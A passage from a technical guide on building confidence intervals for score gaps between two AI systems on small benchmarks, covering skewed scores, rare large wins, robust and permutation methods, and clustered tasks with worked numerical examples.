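*A Sheet of Maple to Compute Second-Order Edgeworth Expansions and Related Quantities* (2018) derives the same coefficients by computer algebra. The coefficient of the kurtosis $\kappa$ is $z(z^2-3)/12$, where $z$ is the normal multiplier. At 95% confidence ($z = 1.96$) this coefficient is small and positive, so long symmetric tails slightly raise coverage. Squared skewness has about 15 times as much weight at that level, with the opposite sign. At 90% confidence the coefficient of $\kappa$ is negative, so long symmetric tails slightly lower coverage.

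When skewness is strong, the formula correctly predicts the direction of the change in the miss rate but is a poor guide to its size. For a standard log-normal distribution, which has a skewness of 6.2 and an excess kurtosis of 111, the formula predicts miss rates of 20% with 50 observations, 13% with 100 and 6.5% with 500. The simulated rates are 10.0%, 8.2% and 5.9%. With ten or thirty tasks, the formula is therefore better for judging which property matters than for correcting an interval.

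The misses also fall mostly on one side. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) shows that the t-statistic is twice as skewed as the sample mean, in the opposite direction. If system A's advantage comes from rare large wins, the interval will too often lie entirely below the true gap and understate that advantage. For exponential data, which have a skewness of 2, more than 4,578 observations are needed to bring the miss rate at each end within a tenth of the intended 2.5%.

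### When subtraction removes the skewness

Pairing can remove skewness as well as variance, because a shared task difficulty cancels however skewed it is. If the parts specific to each system, $a$ and $b$, are independent, their third moments subtract:

$$\mu_3(a - b) = \mu_3(a) - \mu_3(b)$$

When two systems' scores are equally skewed, their differences have no skewness, which helps explain why the paired t-interval has performed well on bounded scores.

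When scores measure money, time or cost, a harder task often multiplies both systems' scores by a similar factor instead of adding a similar amount. If system A always needs 20% less time than system B, the difference on each task is 20% of B's time, so the differences are exactly as skewed as the times themselves. Subtraction removes most of the skewness only if the systems differ by similar amounts on easy and hard tasks.

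In a comparison of separate groups, the group sizes matter too. The third moment of the measured gap is:

$$\frac{\mu_3(A)}{N_A^2} - \frac{\mu_3(B)}{N_B^2}$$

With equal groups and equally skewed scores, the two terms cancel. With 3 and 27 tasks, the larger group's term is only 1/81 the size of the other, so they barely cancel. This is why log-normal errors did so much harm in Imbens and Kolesár's simulation with groups of 3 and 27. They point out that an interval symmetric around the estimate may be a poor choice when the errors are asymmetric.

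Equal group sizes don't help if only one group is skewed. Müller simulated trials with 25 units per group and a log-normal treatment effect in one group, as if the treatment helped a few people enormously. The t-test at the 5% level had a false-positive rate of 8.9%. A new agent that occasionally finds a far better algorithm would have scores skewed in the same way.

### A larger win and weaker evidence

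A single extreme value can make the t-interval much wider. Suppose the scores in the ten-task dataset are in dollars, and A's lead on task 6 is $380 instead of $38. The mean difference rises from 13 to 47, but the standard error grows by a larger factor, from 6.0 to 37.4. The t-statistic, which is the mean divided by its standard error, therefore falls from 2.16 to 1.26, and the t-interval widens from (-0.6, 26.6) to (-37, 132).

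A has done better than before, yet the evidence for A looks weaker. If the win on task 6 grows to a very large amount $x$ while the other nine differences stay the same, the mean approaches $x/10$. The sum of squared deviations approaches $x^2(1 - 1/10)$, so the variance approaches $x^2/10$ and the standard error also approaches $x/10$. The t-statistic therefore approaches 1 as the win grows. A t-statistic close to 1 in a small evaluation can mean that one task dominates the result, so readers should look at the individual differences before concluding that the systems are similar.

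The choice of robust variance makes little difference. The standard error is 35.4 with HC0 and 39.4 with HC3, and there are nine degrees of freedom regardless.

### The rare task that the sample leaves out

An interval that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide, because readers get no sign that the estimate is uncertain. Suppose that on 95% of tasks in the wider population, the differences between A and B scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that on the other 5%, A leads by 100 points. The true score gap is then 5 points.

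The probability that a random sample of 20 tasks contains none of the rare ones is:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

In these samples the mean is close to zero and the t-interval extends about 0.9 points on each side, so it misses the true gap of 5. Nearly all the other samples give an interval that contains the true gap. Coverage is therefore about 64%, even though every sample is drawn at random.

For the interval to contain the true gap in samples that miss the rare tasks, the multiplier would have to be about 11 instead of 2.09, or more than 100 if A's lead on those tasks were 1,000 points. No HC version or rule for the degrees of freedom widens the interval nearly that much, because they all start from the spread of the sampled tasks, which is too small when the rare tasks are missing. The bootstrap has the same weakness.

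With 59 tasks, the probability of drawing none of the rare tasks falls below 5%. An evaluator needs about $3/p$ tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one task of a type that makes up a small share $p$ of the population.

### The theorem of Bahadur and Savage

A better interval can't solve this problem in general, because no useful interval for a mean is valid for all distributions. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. If a method has at least 95% coverage for every distribution with a finite mean, its interval must contain any given number with a probability of at least 95%, whatever distribution the data come from. For example, an interval for a gap of 13 dollars would have to include a million dollars at least 95% of the time.

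The rare-task example contains most of the proof, and *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a short proof along the same lines. Suppose a method returns the same finite interval whenever all 20 differences are zero. In a population where one task in a thousand has a large difference and the rest have none, about 98% of samples contain only zeros and give that interval. If the rare difference is large enough, the true mean lies outside the interval, so the method's coverage is at most 2%. A method can avoid this only if its interval is almost always enormous.

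The theorem holds just as strongly for distributions with a finite variance, even if all their higher moments must also be finite. It is also consistent with the central limit theorem. For each distribution with a finite variance, the t-interval's coverage approaches 95% as the number of tasks grows, but the number needed depends on the distribution and has no upper limit.

Every usable interval for a mean therefore relies on an assumption about values that the sample may not contain. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) describes one of the simplest assumptions, a known upper limit $\sigma_{max}$ on the standard deviation. Chebyshev's inequality then guarantees 95% coverage for an interval that extends $4.47\,\sigma_{max}/\sqrt{n}$ on each side of the sample mean. With ten tasks and a limit of 30 points, the interval extends 42 points on each side.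 The ten tasks can't confirm the limit, so the evaluator needs to get it from another source.

### Ratios and logarithms

For speed-ups and costs, many evaluators analyse the logarithm of the ratio between two systems instead of the difference. Exponentiating the ends of the t-interval gives an interval for the geometric mean of the ratios. *Lessons Learned* (2025) defends this choice for code optimisation with the example that a better algorithm can make one program 1,000 times faster, and that speed-up would dominate an arithmetic mean. In *CompoundingKernel*, removing the problem with the 1,062-fold speed-up lowers the geometric mean only from 4.40 to 4.29.

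Taking logarithms also makes the comparison symmetric. If A is twice as fast as B on one task and half as fast on another, the arithmetic mean of relative speeds is 1.25 for both A relative to B and B relative to A. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

Taking logarithms changes the comparison from arithmetic means to geometric means. Suppose nine tasks cost $1.00 each with system B and $0.80 with system A, while a tenth costs $100 with B and $150 with A. A is 15% cheaper by the geometric mean, but its total bill is 44% higher. A customer who pays the bill needs the arithmetic mean, and Müller notes that no robust method can turn an interval for the mean of a logarithm into one for the mean itself.

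Taking logarithms may not remove all the skewness, either. If the logarithms were symmetric, the geometric mean would equal the median, but across the 37 entries in *Compiler-Grounded Hierarchical Diagnosis for LLM-Based Triton Kernel Optimization* (2026), the geometric mean is 4.35 and the median is 2.73.

Failed tasks are another difficulty because they have no speed-up to measure. Budanaz and colleagues compare speeds only on the problems that both versions of an agent solve, and report the success rate separately. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure as no speed-up in its geometric mean. An agent that fails on the hardest problems could look better under the first rule than under the second.

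Liu and colleagues' main score is the share of running time saved, which lies between 0 and 1. A program that runs twice as fast scores 0.5, and one that runs 1,000 times as fast scores 0.999. Across 32 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averages 67.4% to Claude Opus 5.5's 59.4%, but Opus has the higher geometric mean speed-up, 3.94 against 3.83. The average share saved suits a user whose programs all take about equally long, since it then equals the share of total time saved. A bounded score limits the influence of huge speed-ups, but failures can still make it lopsided. Three of Opus's runs count as zero because the provider's safety system stopped them.

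### Trimmed means and medians

A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the values at each end. In the ten-task dataset, dropping the smallest and largest differences removes -17 and 38 and leaves eight with a mean of 13.6. If the win on task 6 were 380 instead of 38, trimming would still remove it and the mean would stay the same. The usual standard error for a trimmed mean is calculated by replacing each dropped value with the nearest remaining one, then adjusting for the smaller sample. With seven degrees of freedom, the interval runs from -2.7 to 30.0 whether the win is 38 or 380.

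The median of the ten differences is 15.5, and an interval for the population median needs no standard error. Each difference has an even chance of lying above the population median, so the range from the second-smallest difference to the second-largest contains that median in at least 97.9% of studies. This range is -12 to 33, again with or without the extreme value. Bahadur and Savage's theorem doesn't apply to medians, because a rare value can't move a median far.

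That stability is also a drawback, because the median can miss rare but large wins. In the example where A leads by 100 points on one task in twenty, the median difference is about zero, and an accurate interval for it does not reflect A's advantage. *CudaForge* (2025), which tests code generation on a subset of 25 tasks, describes the median as a measure of typical behaviour. That is useful to someone who will run one ordinary task, but for someone who will run thousands and add up the savings, the rare wins may be the main reason to choose A.

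The median of the differences can also differ from the difference of the medians. Systems A and B have median scores of 60 and 52, which are 8 points apart, while the median of their differences is 15.5 points.

### Sign and permutation tests

The sign test counts wins and ignores their size. A wins seven of the ten tasks, and if each system were equally likely to win each task, a split at least this uneven would occur 34% of the time. For ratings and continuous scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, and suggests the sign test as a more cautious alternative. The Wilcoxon p-value here is 0.08. Neither result would change if the 38-point win were a 380-point win.

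A sign-flip permutation test uses the actual sizes of the differences. If the two systems were interchangeable, each difference could equally have had the opposite sign, so the analyst tries all 1,024 combinations of signs. In 68 of them, the gap in either direction is at least as large as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 0.066. With the 380-point win, the count is still 68, but the t-test's p-value rises from 0.06 to 0.24. Budanaz and colleagues use a paired test of this type for speed and cost.

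The permutation test is only a partial solution because it assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero if neither system is better, and a mean gap of zero doesn't guarantee that. Suppose that B leads by 1 point on 95% of tasks and A leads by 19 points on the other 5%. The mean gap is zero, yet in 36% of 20-task samples B leads by 1 point on every task, and the permutation test gives a p-value of about two in a million. The test correctly shows that the systems aren't interchangeable, but an analyst who reads the result as a difference in mean scores will be wrong at least 36% of the time.

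### Corrections for skewness

In 1978, N. J. Johnson proposed a correction that keeps the mean as the target. It estimates the skewness $\hat\gamma$ from the sample and adjusts the t-statistic $T$:

$$T + \frac{\hat\gamma}{6\sqrt n}\left(1 + 2T^2\right)$$

The simplest form of the correction moves both ends of the t-interval towards the long tail by $\frac{\hat\gamma}{6\sqrt n}(1+2t^2)$ standard errors, where $t$ is the usual multiplier. The table compares the corrected interval with others on the ten-task dataset, with and without the extreme win.

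| Method | Target | Win of 38 on task 6 | Win of 380 on task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-interval | Mean | -0.6 to 26.6 | -37 to 132 |
| Johnson, simplest form | Mean | -1.6 to 25.5 | 19 to 188 |
| Trimmed mean | Mean without the extremes | -2.7 to 30.0 | -2.7 to 30.0 |
| Second to ninth difference | Median | -12 to 33 | -12 to 33 |

The original differences have a skewness of only -0.3, so Johnson's correction barely matters. With the 380-point win, the correction moves the interval by 57 points and makes A's lead significant because of one task. Setting Johnson's adjusted statistic equal to the multiplier and solving exactly gives a lower end of -9 and no upper end, so the approximation fails here and the significant result isn't trustworthy.

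More fundamentally, ten tasks are too few to estimate skewness well. By this measure, the skewness of ten numbers can't exceed 2.67, even if they come from a population with a skewness of 50. If the sample doesn't include any of the rare large values, the estimated skewness may be near zero, and the correction then has almost no effect.

Müller instead assumes a particular shape for the tails. The method models the eight largest and eight smallest observations with extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave, and treats the mean of the rest as normally distributed. The interval widens if the extreme values are large or far apart. A version for smaller samples sets apart only four observations at each end. The table shows false-positive rates for 5% tests. The bootstrap in the table resamples the t-statistic.

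| Distribution | t-test, 50 observations | Bootstrap t, 50 | Müller, 50 | Müller's small-sample version, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0% | 5.2% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| Log-normal | 10.0% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Pareto | 13.6% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 7.3% |
| 95% narrow normal, 5% log-normal | 18.8% | 17.6% | 12.2% | 9.3% |

The method works well when the tails are smooth but much less well in the last row, which resembles the rare-task example. For normal data, its intervals are 10% longer than necessary with 50 observations and 42% longer with 25. Müller recommends the standard version for at least 50 observations and the other version for at least 25, so neither suits an evaluation with ten tasks.

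Real data can be as difficult as the invented distributions. Müller drew samples of 100 incomes from each of 300 groups of mortgage applicants, defined by features such as state and loan purpose. The t-test's false-positive rate was below 10% in only about 40% of the groups, while Müller's test did much better.

### Known limits on the scores

If scores have a true minimum and maximum, Bahadur and Savage's theorem no longer rules out a valid interval. Hoeffding's inequality gives one that uses only the range. For paired differences between -100 and 100, the interval extends 86 points on each side with ten tasks, so it runs from -73 to 99 for systems A and B. It has at least 95% coverage for any distribution within the range, but it is so wide that we learn almost nothing from it about which system is better.

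Empirical Bernstein intervals also use the sample standard deviation $s$. In a common two-sided version, with $R$ the width of the range, the half-width is:

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 80}{n}} + \frac{7R\ln 80}{3(n-1)}$$

The last term protects against rare values missing from the sample. With ten tasks it is 227 points, more than the whole range, so the interval is useless. The interval becomes practical with 1,000 tasks and the same standard deviation, when its complete half-width is 3.8 points, compared with 8.6 for Hoeffding and 1.2 for the t-interval.

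*Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs intervals that don't require a known range. If the moments of the distribution satisfy certain restrictions, these intervals are valid at every sample size, and their coverage converges to the stated level as the sample grows. An evaluator with ten tasks would have to assume that those restrictions hold.

Unbounded scores remain unbounded after rescaling, although Arawjo suggests that those from a finite set are easy to convert to a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing every score by the largest one observed leaves the t-statistic and the skewness unchanged, and a score on the next task may exceed that maximum.

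When the value of each task is known in advance, a better sampling plan can help more than any of these formulas. In a set of freelance jobs with listed prices, an evaluator can test both systems on all the jobs worth thousands of dollars and on a random sample of the cheap ones. Random sampling then affects only the cheap jobs, where no single result can change the total by much. The plan doesn't work for speed-ups, because nobody knows which program can be made 1,000 times faster until an agent has done it.

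## When tasks are not independent

Every correction so far assumes that the result on one task gives no information about the result on another, but many task lists violate this assumption. If five of ten bugs come from one codebase and an agent can't start that codebase's test suite, it will probably fail all five. The ten tasks then provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones, and an interval calculated as if they were independent is too narrow.

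### How tasks come to be related

Miller's two common examples of related tasks are reading tests that ask several questions about one passage and the benchmark MGSM, which asks each school mathematics problem in ten languages. Tasks built from the same template are also related. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, averages about 45 questions per underlying rule. In Anglin's tests of text classifiers, the related items are texts by the same author.

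A group of related tasks is called a cluster. Ignoring clusters makes confidence intervals unreliable only when the evaluator draws tasks in groups. In one of Anglin's simulations, the texts were a simple random sample from the whole population, and intervals that ignored authorship had about 95% coverage. But evaluators usually choose a few codebases or passages and then write several tasks for each, so an unusual codebase affects several scores at once.

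### How much the variance grows

Suppose $n$ tasks form clusters of $m$ tasks each. Every paired difference has variance $\sigma^2$, and two differences in the same cluster have correlation $r$. The variance of the sum of all the differences contains $n$ variances, plus a covariance of $r\sigma^2$ between each task and its $m-1$ neighbours. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,r\bigr]$$

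Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of tasks by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. The table shows the result for 30 tasks from six codebases, five from each.

| Correlation within codebases | Design effect | Effective number of tasks | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
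| 0 | 1.0 | 30 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 21 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 14 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 10 | 73% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6 | 124% |

Even a weak correlation within clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with 25 test prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, where the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is therefore 29% of the number of prompts.

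Adding tasks to existing clusters can't reduce the variance below $r\sigma^2/C$, where $C$ is the number of clusters. Anglin compares two ways to spend a budget of 400 labelled texts when the correlation is 0.1 and the classifier is right 90% of the time. The interval extends 4.3 percentage points on each side with 10 texts per author and 9.3 with 50.

### The correlation between paired differences

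For a score gap, $r$ is the correlation between paired differences, which may be much lower than the correlation between raw scores. If a mathematics problem is hard in all ten languages, both systems score badly on all ten versions, and subtracting one system's scores from the other's removes the shared difficulty. The part of the gap that varies from cluster to cluster remains. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which tests AI edits to large code files, accordingly defines its correlation and design effect on paired differences.

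In *DiagnosticIQ*, raw scores on questions from the same rule have a correlation between 0.87 and 0.91 across 30 models. The design effect is therefore about 40, and the margin for one model's score grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *DiagnosticIQ* concludes that three leading models within one point of each other can't be separated statistically. The 7.5-point margin doesn't establish this, though it may be true, because the margin for a gap depends on the correlation between paired differences on questions from the same rule, which could be far lower.

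The differences can also be more closely related than the raw scores. Suppose the ten tasks attempted by systems A and B come from five codebases, two from each:

| Codebase | Tasks | Paired differences | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 and 6 | 33, 38 | 35.5 |
| II | 4 and 8 | 23, 28 | 25.5 |
| III | 3 and 10 | 8, 23 | 15.5 |
| IV | 5 and 9 | -2, 8 | 3.0 |
| V | 2 and 7 | -12, -17 | -14.5 |

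The estimated correlation within codebases is 0.90 for the differences, but -0.19 for A's scores and -0.51 for B's. This could happen if each codebase had one easy and one hard task, while A was better at the programming language of codebase I and B at that of codebase V. An analyst who checked only each system's scores for clustering would miss the clustering in the differences. All three estimates are rough because they come from only five pairs.

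### The clustered sandwich variance

HC0 to HC3 can't correct for related tasks, because they leave out the covariances between observations. The clustered sandwich variance adds up the residuals within each cluster *before* squaring them, so the square includes every product of two residuals from the same cluster. For the mean of paired differences, the simplest version, CR0, is:

$$V_{CR0} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\left(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\right)^2$$

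This is also Miller's formula for comparing two models on clustered questions. If the residuals in a cluster tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and the variance rises. For the five codebases the sums are 45, 25, 5, -20 and -55, and their squares add up to 6,100. Dividing by 100 gives a variance of 61 and a standard error of 7.81.

CR0 is too small on average when there are few clusters, for the same reason that HC0 is too small with few observations: each cluster pulls the mean towards itself. The corrections parallel the HC series. In a regression, they multiply the residuals $e_c$ of each cluster by a matrix $A_c$:

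$$(X^\top X)^{-1}\left(\sum_c X_c^\top A_c\,e_c e_c^\top A_c\,X_c\right)(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

Here $X_c$ contains the rows of $X$ that belong to cluster $c$, and $H_c = X_c(X^\top X)^{-1}X_c^\top$ is the analogue of leverage for a whole cluster. For a mean of differences, the matrices reduce to simple factors that depend on $p_c$, the share of all tasks in cluster $c$.

| Version | $A_c$ | Factor for a mean | Standard error, ten tasks |
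|---|---|---|---|
| CR0 | $I$ | $1$ | 7.81 |
| CR1 | $\sqrt{C/(C-1)}\;I$ | $C/(C-1)$ | 8.73 |
| CR2 | $(I-H_c)^{-1/2}$ | $1/(1-p_c)$ | 8.73 |
| CR3 | $(I-H_c)^{-1}$ | $1/(1-p_c)^2$ | 9.76 |

Bell and McCaffrey introduced CR2 in the same 2002 article as their degrees of freedom. Like HC2, CR2 is exactly unbiased if the errors follow an assumed pattern, usually independence and equal variances. The assumption sets only the size of the small-sample adjustment, and the products of residuals still measure the dependence between errors.

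When clusters are equal in size, the analyst can compute the CR2 standard error without matrices by averaging the differences within each codebase and treating the five averages as five observations. Their variance is 381.25, so the standard error is the square root of 381.25/5, or 8.73. Five observations leave four degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.776.

| Method | Standard error | Multiplier | Interval |
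|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent tasks | 6.01 | 2.262 | -0.6 to 26.6 |
| CR0, normal margin | 7.81 | 1.960 | -2.3 to 28.3 |
| CR2, t with 4 degrees of freedom | 8.73 | 2.776 | -11.2 to 37.2 |

The CR2 interval is 78% wider than the one for independent tasks. The larger standard error accounts for most of the increase and the larger multiplier for the rest. If the differences are normal and the true correlation is 0.9, the ordinary t-interval contains the true gap in about 82% of studies. The smallest true gap that the evaluation would detect 80% of the time rises from about 19 points to about 32.

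The bootstrap needs both corrections too. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters instead of single items, which preserves the dependence within clusters. But with five codebases, the bootstrap standard error is 7.81, the same as with CR0.

The wider interval applies to comparing A and B on codebases beyond the five tested. A company that will work only on these five can treat the codebases as fixed, so the only sampling error comes from the choice of tasks within each one. The standard error then falls to 2.0 points, and the interval, with five degrees of freedom, runs from 7.9 to 18.1.

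### The effect on real benchmarks

Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM. The last column below gives the correlation that the design-effect formula implies for clusters of average size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
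| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.3 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its clustered standard error is more than twice as large. These standard errors are for single scores, so the effect on a gap between two models could be smaller. With 250 clusters or more, the uncorrected formula (CR0) has almost no bias and 1.96 is close to the right multiplier, so CR0 works well here, though not with five codebases.

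### Degrees of freedom come from clusters

The clustered version of the Bell-McCaffrey degrees of freedom uses the same matching of mean and variance as the version for independent data. For a mean of paired differences, it is:

$$\frac{1}{K} = \sum_c p_c^2 + \sum_{c \neq c'} \frac{p_c^2\,p_{c'}^2}{(1-p_c)(1-p_{c'})}$$

The formula depends only on the shares $p_c$, so doubling the number of tasks in every codebase leaves the degrees of freedom unchanged. Five codebases with equal numbers of tasks give 4 degrees of freedom. If one codebase supplied six of the ten tasks and four others supplied one each, there would be about 2.1 degrees of freedom, and the multiplier would be just above 4.

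Imbens and Kolesár tested these methods on a regression in which half the error variance was shared within each cluster. The table gives the percentage coverage of nominal 95% intervals. In the third design, five clusters had 10 observations and five had 50. In the last, only three of 50 clusters received a treatment, which resembles testing one system on tasks from three codebases and the other on tasks from 47 others.

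| Method | 5 clusters | 10, equal | 10, unequal | 50, equal | 50, three treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters ignored, 1.96 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 80.8 | 69.9 |
| CR0, 1.96 | 73.9 | 84.7 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 78.6 |
| Stata's CR1, $C-1$ | 90.3 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 94.0 | 80.0 |
| CR2, 1.96 | 84.7 | 89.2 | 87.2 | 93.7 | 83.8 |
| CR2, $C-1$ | 93.6 | 93.0 | 91.3 | 94.3 | 84.5 |
| CR2, Bell-McCaffrey | 95.3 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 96.6 |

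With 50 clusters, almost any clustered method works if the design is balanced, but most need far more clusters if it is unbalanced. The Bell-McCaffrey degrees of freedom were 28 in the balanced design with 50 clusters and 2.3 when only three of the 50 were treated, while $C-1$ is 49 in both. With five clusters, a wild bootstrap that imposes the null hypothesis also had good coverage (94.0%), but its median interval was about five times as wide as the Bell-McCaffrey one.

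Imbens and Kolesár also proposed estimating a common correlation within clusters and using it to calculate the degrees of freedom. This raised coverage to about 97% in the designs with 5 and 10 clusters, so the intervals were slightly too wide. For paired differences in clusters of equal size, both methods give $C-1$ degrees of freedom.

The original CR2 correction is undefined for some regressions with many constants, such as one for every state and every year. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2018), in *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing*, redefined it so that it always exists and extended the degrees of freedom to tests of several coefficients at once. They simulated 1,944 combinations of conditions with 15, 30 or 50 clusters. With 15 clusters, a nominal 5% test using CR1 and $C-1$ degrees of freedom had a false-positive rate as high as 12.7% for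 the simplest hypotheses and 68.7% for the most complex. The false-positive rate of their own test stayed between 1.9% and 5.4% with at least 30 clusters. In some unbalanced designs with 15 clusters, their test almost never rejected the null hypothesis, so it could miss real differences.

The results are encouraging for paired evaluations, in which both systems get the same tasks. The degrees of freedom came closest to $C-1$ when every cluster contained every treatment, as in a paired evaluation. The false-positive rates also changed little when the errors departed from the assumed pattern.

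Software can still give the wrong standard error if the analyst enters all twenty scores with one constant per task. Stata's version of CR1 also multiplies the variance by $(N-1)/(N-k)$, which is 19/9 here. With this factor, clustering by codebase gives a standard error of 12.7 points, while CR2 gives the correct 8.7. Pustejovsky and Tipton cite guidance against using Stata's factor when there are many constants and small clusters.

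CR3 is more conservative. *Guidance for Addressing Individual Time Effects* (2026), a simulation study of clustered medical trials, notes that CR3 may further reduce false positives in very small samples, with some loss of power.

With around twenty clusters, the corrections seldom overturn a strong result. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), which had 22 clusters of related prompts, a wild cluster bootstrap raised the p-value of the main finding from 0.0002 to 0.0018. Replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution with 21 degrees of freedom would have raised it to about 0.0013, so the change of distribution accounts for most of the increase.

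### Bowyer and colleagues' clustered experiment

Bowyer and colleagues were more pessimistic about clustered standard errors. They simulated one system's passes and fails on 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters of five questions, with an average correlation within clusters of about 0.6. With few clusters, the intervals based on clustered standard errors fell well short of their nominal coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters came close to nominal coverage for every number of clusters.

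The experiment's clustered interval combined the CR0 standard error with a normal multiplier, and both are too small when there are few clusters. For normally distributed cluster averages, this combination has 60% coverage with 2 clusters, 87% with 6, 93% with 20 and 94% with 60. CR2 with a t multiplier has 95% coverage in all four cases, although the multiplier is 12.7 with 2 clusters. The experiment therefore isn't evidence against CR2 with a t-interval. It doesn't support that interval for pass/fail scores either, because the standard error is zero when a system passes every task in every cluster.

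Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available frequentist method (one that needs no prior) for such data. However, Korn and Graubard proposed one for survey data in 1998, and Dean and Pagano modified it in 2015. The modified version divides the number of tasks by the design effect, multiplies the result by $(1.96/t)^2$, where $t$ has $C-1$ degrees of freedom, and uses this reduced number in a standard formula such as Wilson's. Suppose a system passes 17 of 20 tasks drawn from five codebases, with a correlation of 0.2 between tasks from the same codebase. The 20 tasks then count as 6.2, and the interval widens from 64%–95% to 46%–97%.

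Anglin tested this adjustment on classifiers that were right 90% of the time, with about 30 texts per author and a correlation near 0.1. An interval that ignored authorship had about 65% coverage. With 20 authors, an interval similar to Wilson's had 93.0% coverage when adjusted only for the design effect and 94.7% with both adjustments.

### Multilevel and Bayesian models

A multilevel model describes the clusters explicitly. For paired differences, the simplest one is:

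$$d_{ic} = \mu + g_c + e_{ic}$$

Here $\mu$ is the true score gap, $g_c$ is codebase $c$'s deviation from it, and $e_{ic}$ is the remaining variation of task $i$. In the usual model, $g_c$ and $e_{ic}$ are normal, with variances $\tau^2$ and $\omega^2$ that are the same in every codebase. The correlation between two tasks in the same codebase is then $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\omega^2)$.

On the ten-task dataset, the model estimates a gap of 13 points with a standard error of 8.73, as CR2 does. With equal clusters, the model does not improve the interval for the overall gap, but it can also estimate the gap in each codebase. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains this method, called partial pooling, for language-model evaluations. Estimates based on few observations move towards the overall mean, while those based on plenty of data stay close to their own average.

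When cluster sizes differ, the model gives each task in a large cluster less weight, which can make the estimate more precise. But if A's lead is larger in the codebases with the most tasks, the reweighting also lowers the estimated gap. The analyst therefore has to assume that the gap in a codebase is unrelated to its number of tasks. CR2 doesn't need this assumption when the target is the average over tasks.

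A statistical model can also leave out how much the gap between systems varies from task to task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of the same scientific papers. Its multilevel model, which supports the findings of a simpler paired analysis, gives each paper its own starting level, with a correlation of 0.25 to 0.29, but assumes that the gap between reviewers is the same for every paper. A similar model for systems A and B would account for some codebases being harder than others, but those differences cancel anyway when the two scores are subtracted. It would give a standard error of 6.0 instead of 8.7. The most cautious model in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI grading, avoids this mistake by allowing each AI model to do unexpectedly well or badly on particular items.

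Estimates of $\tau^2$ are poor when there are few clusters. If the true correlation is 0.3, an analyst with five pairs of tasks will estimate $\tau^2$ as zero in about 28% of studies. In those studies the data happen to show no clustering, so the fitted model treats correlated tasks as independent.

A Bayesian model can prevent this with a prior that makes a value of zero unlikely, but the prior then strongly affects the width of the interval. With five equal clusters and a standard uninformative prior on the mean and variance of the cluster averages, the Bayesian interval is again -11.2 to 37.2. Even if an evaluator knew that the standard error was exactly 8.73, and so could use a multiplier of 1.96, the interval would still be -4.1 to 30.1.

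In the clustered experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew the strength of the correlation from the same distribution that their Bayesian model used as its prior. Their additional tests changed the distribution of the overall pass rate but not the prior for the correlation. Good coverage with two clusters therefore depends on a prior that evaluators can't check with so few clusters. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a similar model for one system with few runs per task, and assumes that all the tasks' success rates come from one distribution.

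### Clusters that nobody has labelled

Clustered variances and multilevel models require information about which tasks belong together. If nobody had recorded each task's codebase, an analyst would have reported the interval from -0.6 to 26.6 and seen no sign of a problem.

An analyst can't recover the missing labels from the scores. Ten tasks can form five pairs in 945 ways, and the CR2 standard error ranges from 1.1 to 8.7 points depending on the pairing. The average variance over all the pairings is 36.1, the same as the ordinary estimate. No pairing gives a larger standard error than the one used here, which joins tasks with neighbouring differences. Searching the scores for related tasks would lead to this pairing even if all ten were independent, and an analyst who wanted a narrow interval could just as easily choose a pairing that gives one.

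With results from many systems, evaluators can use the scores to look for related tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends factor analysis, which looks for groups of items on which the same systems do well or badly, and asks developers to publish the item scores needed for it. Evaluators with two systems and ten tasks have to rely on records of how the tasks were made instead. They can record each task's codebase, author, template and source text when they create it, and choose the clusters before seeing any scores.

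### Errors shared by every task

Some errors affect all the tasks at once. Suppose the test harness, the program that runs the tasks and collects the results, stops every run after ten minutes. If system B is slower and loses 5 points on each task as a result, every paired difference is 5 points too high, and the measured gap is 13 points instead of 8. The distance of each difference from the mean doesn't change, so the standard error is still 6.01, or 8.73 with clustering.

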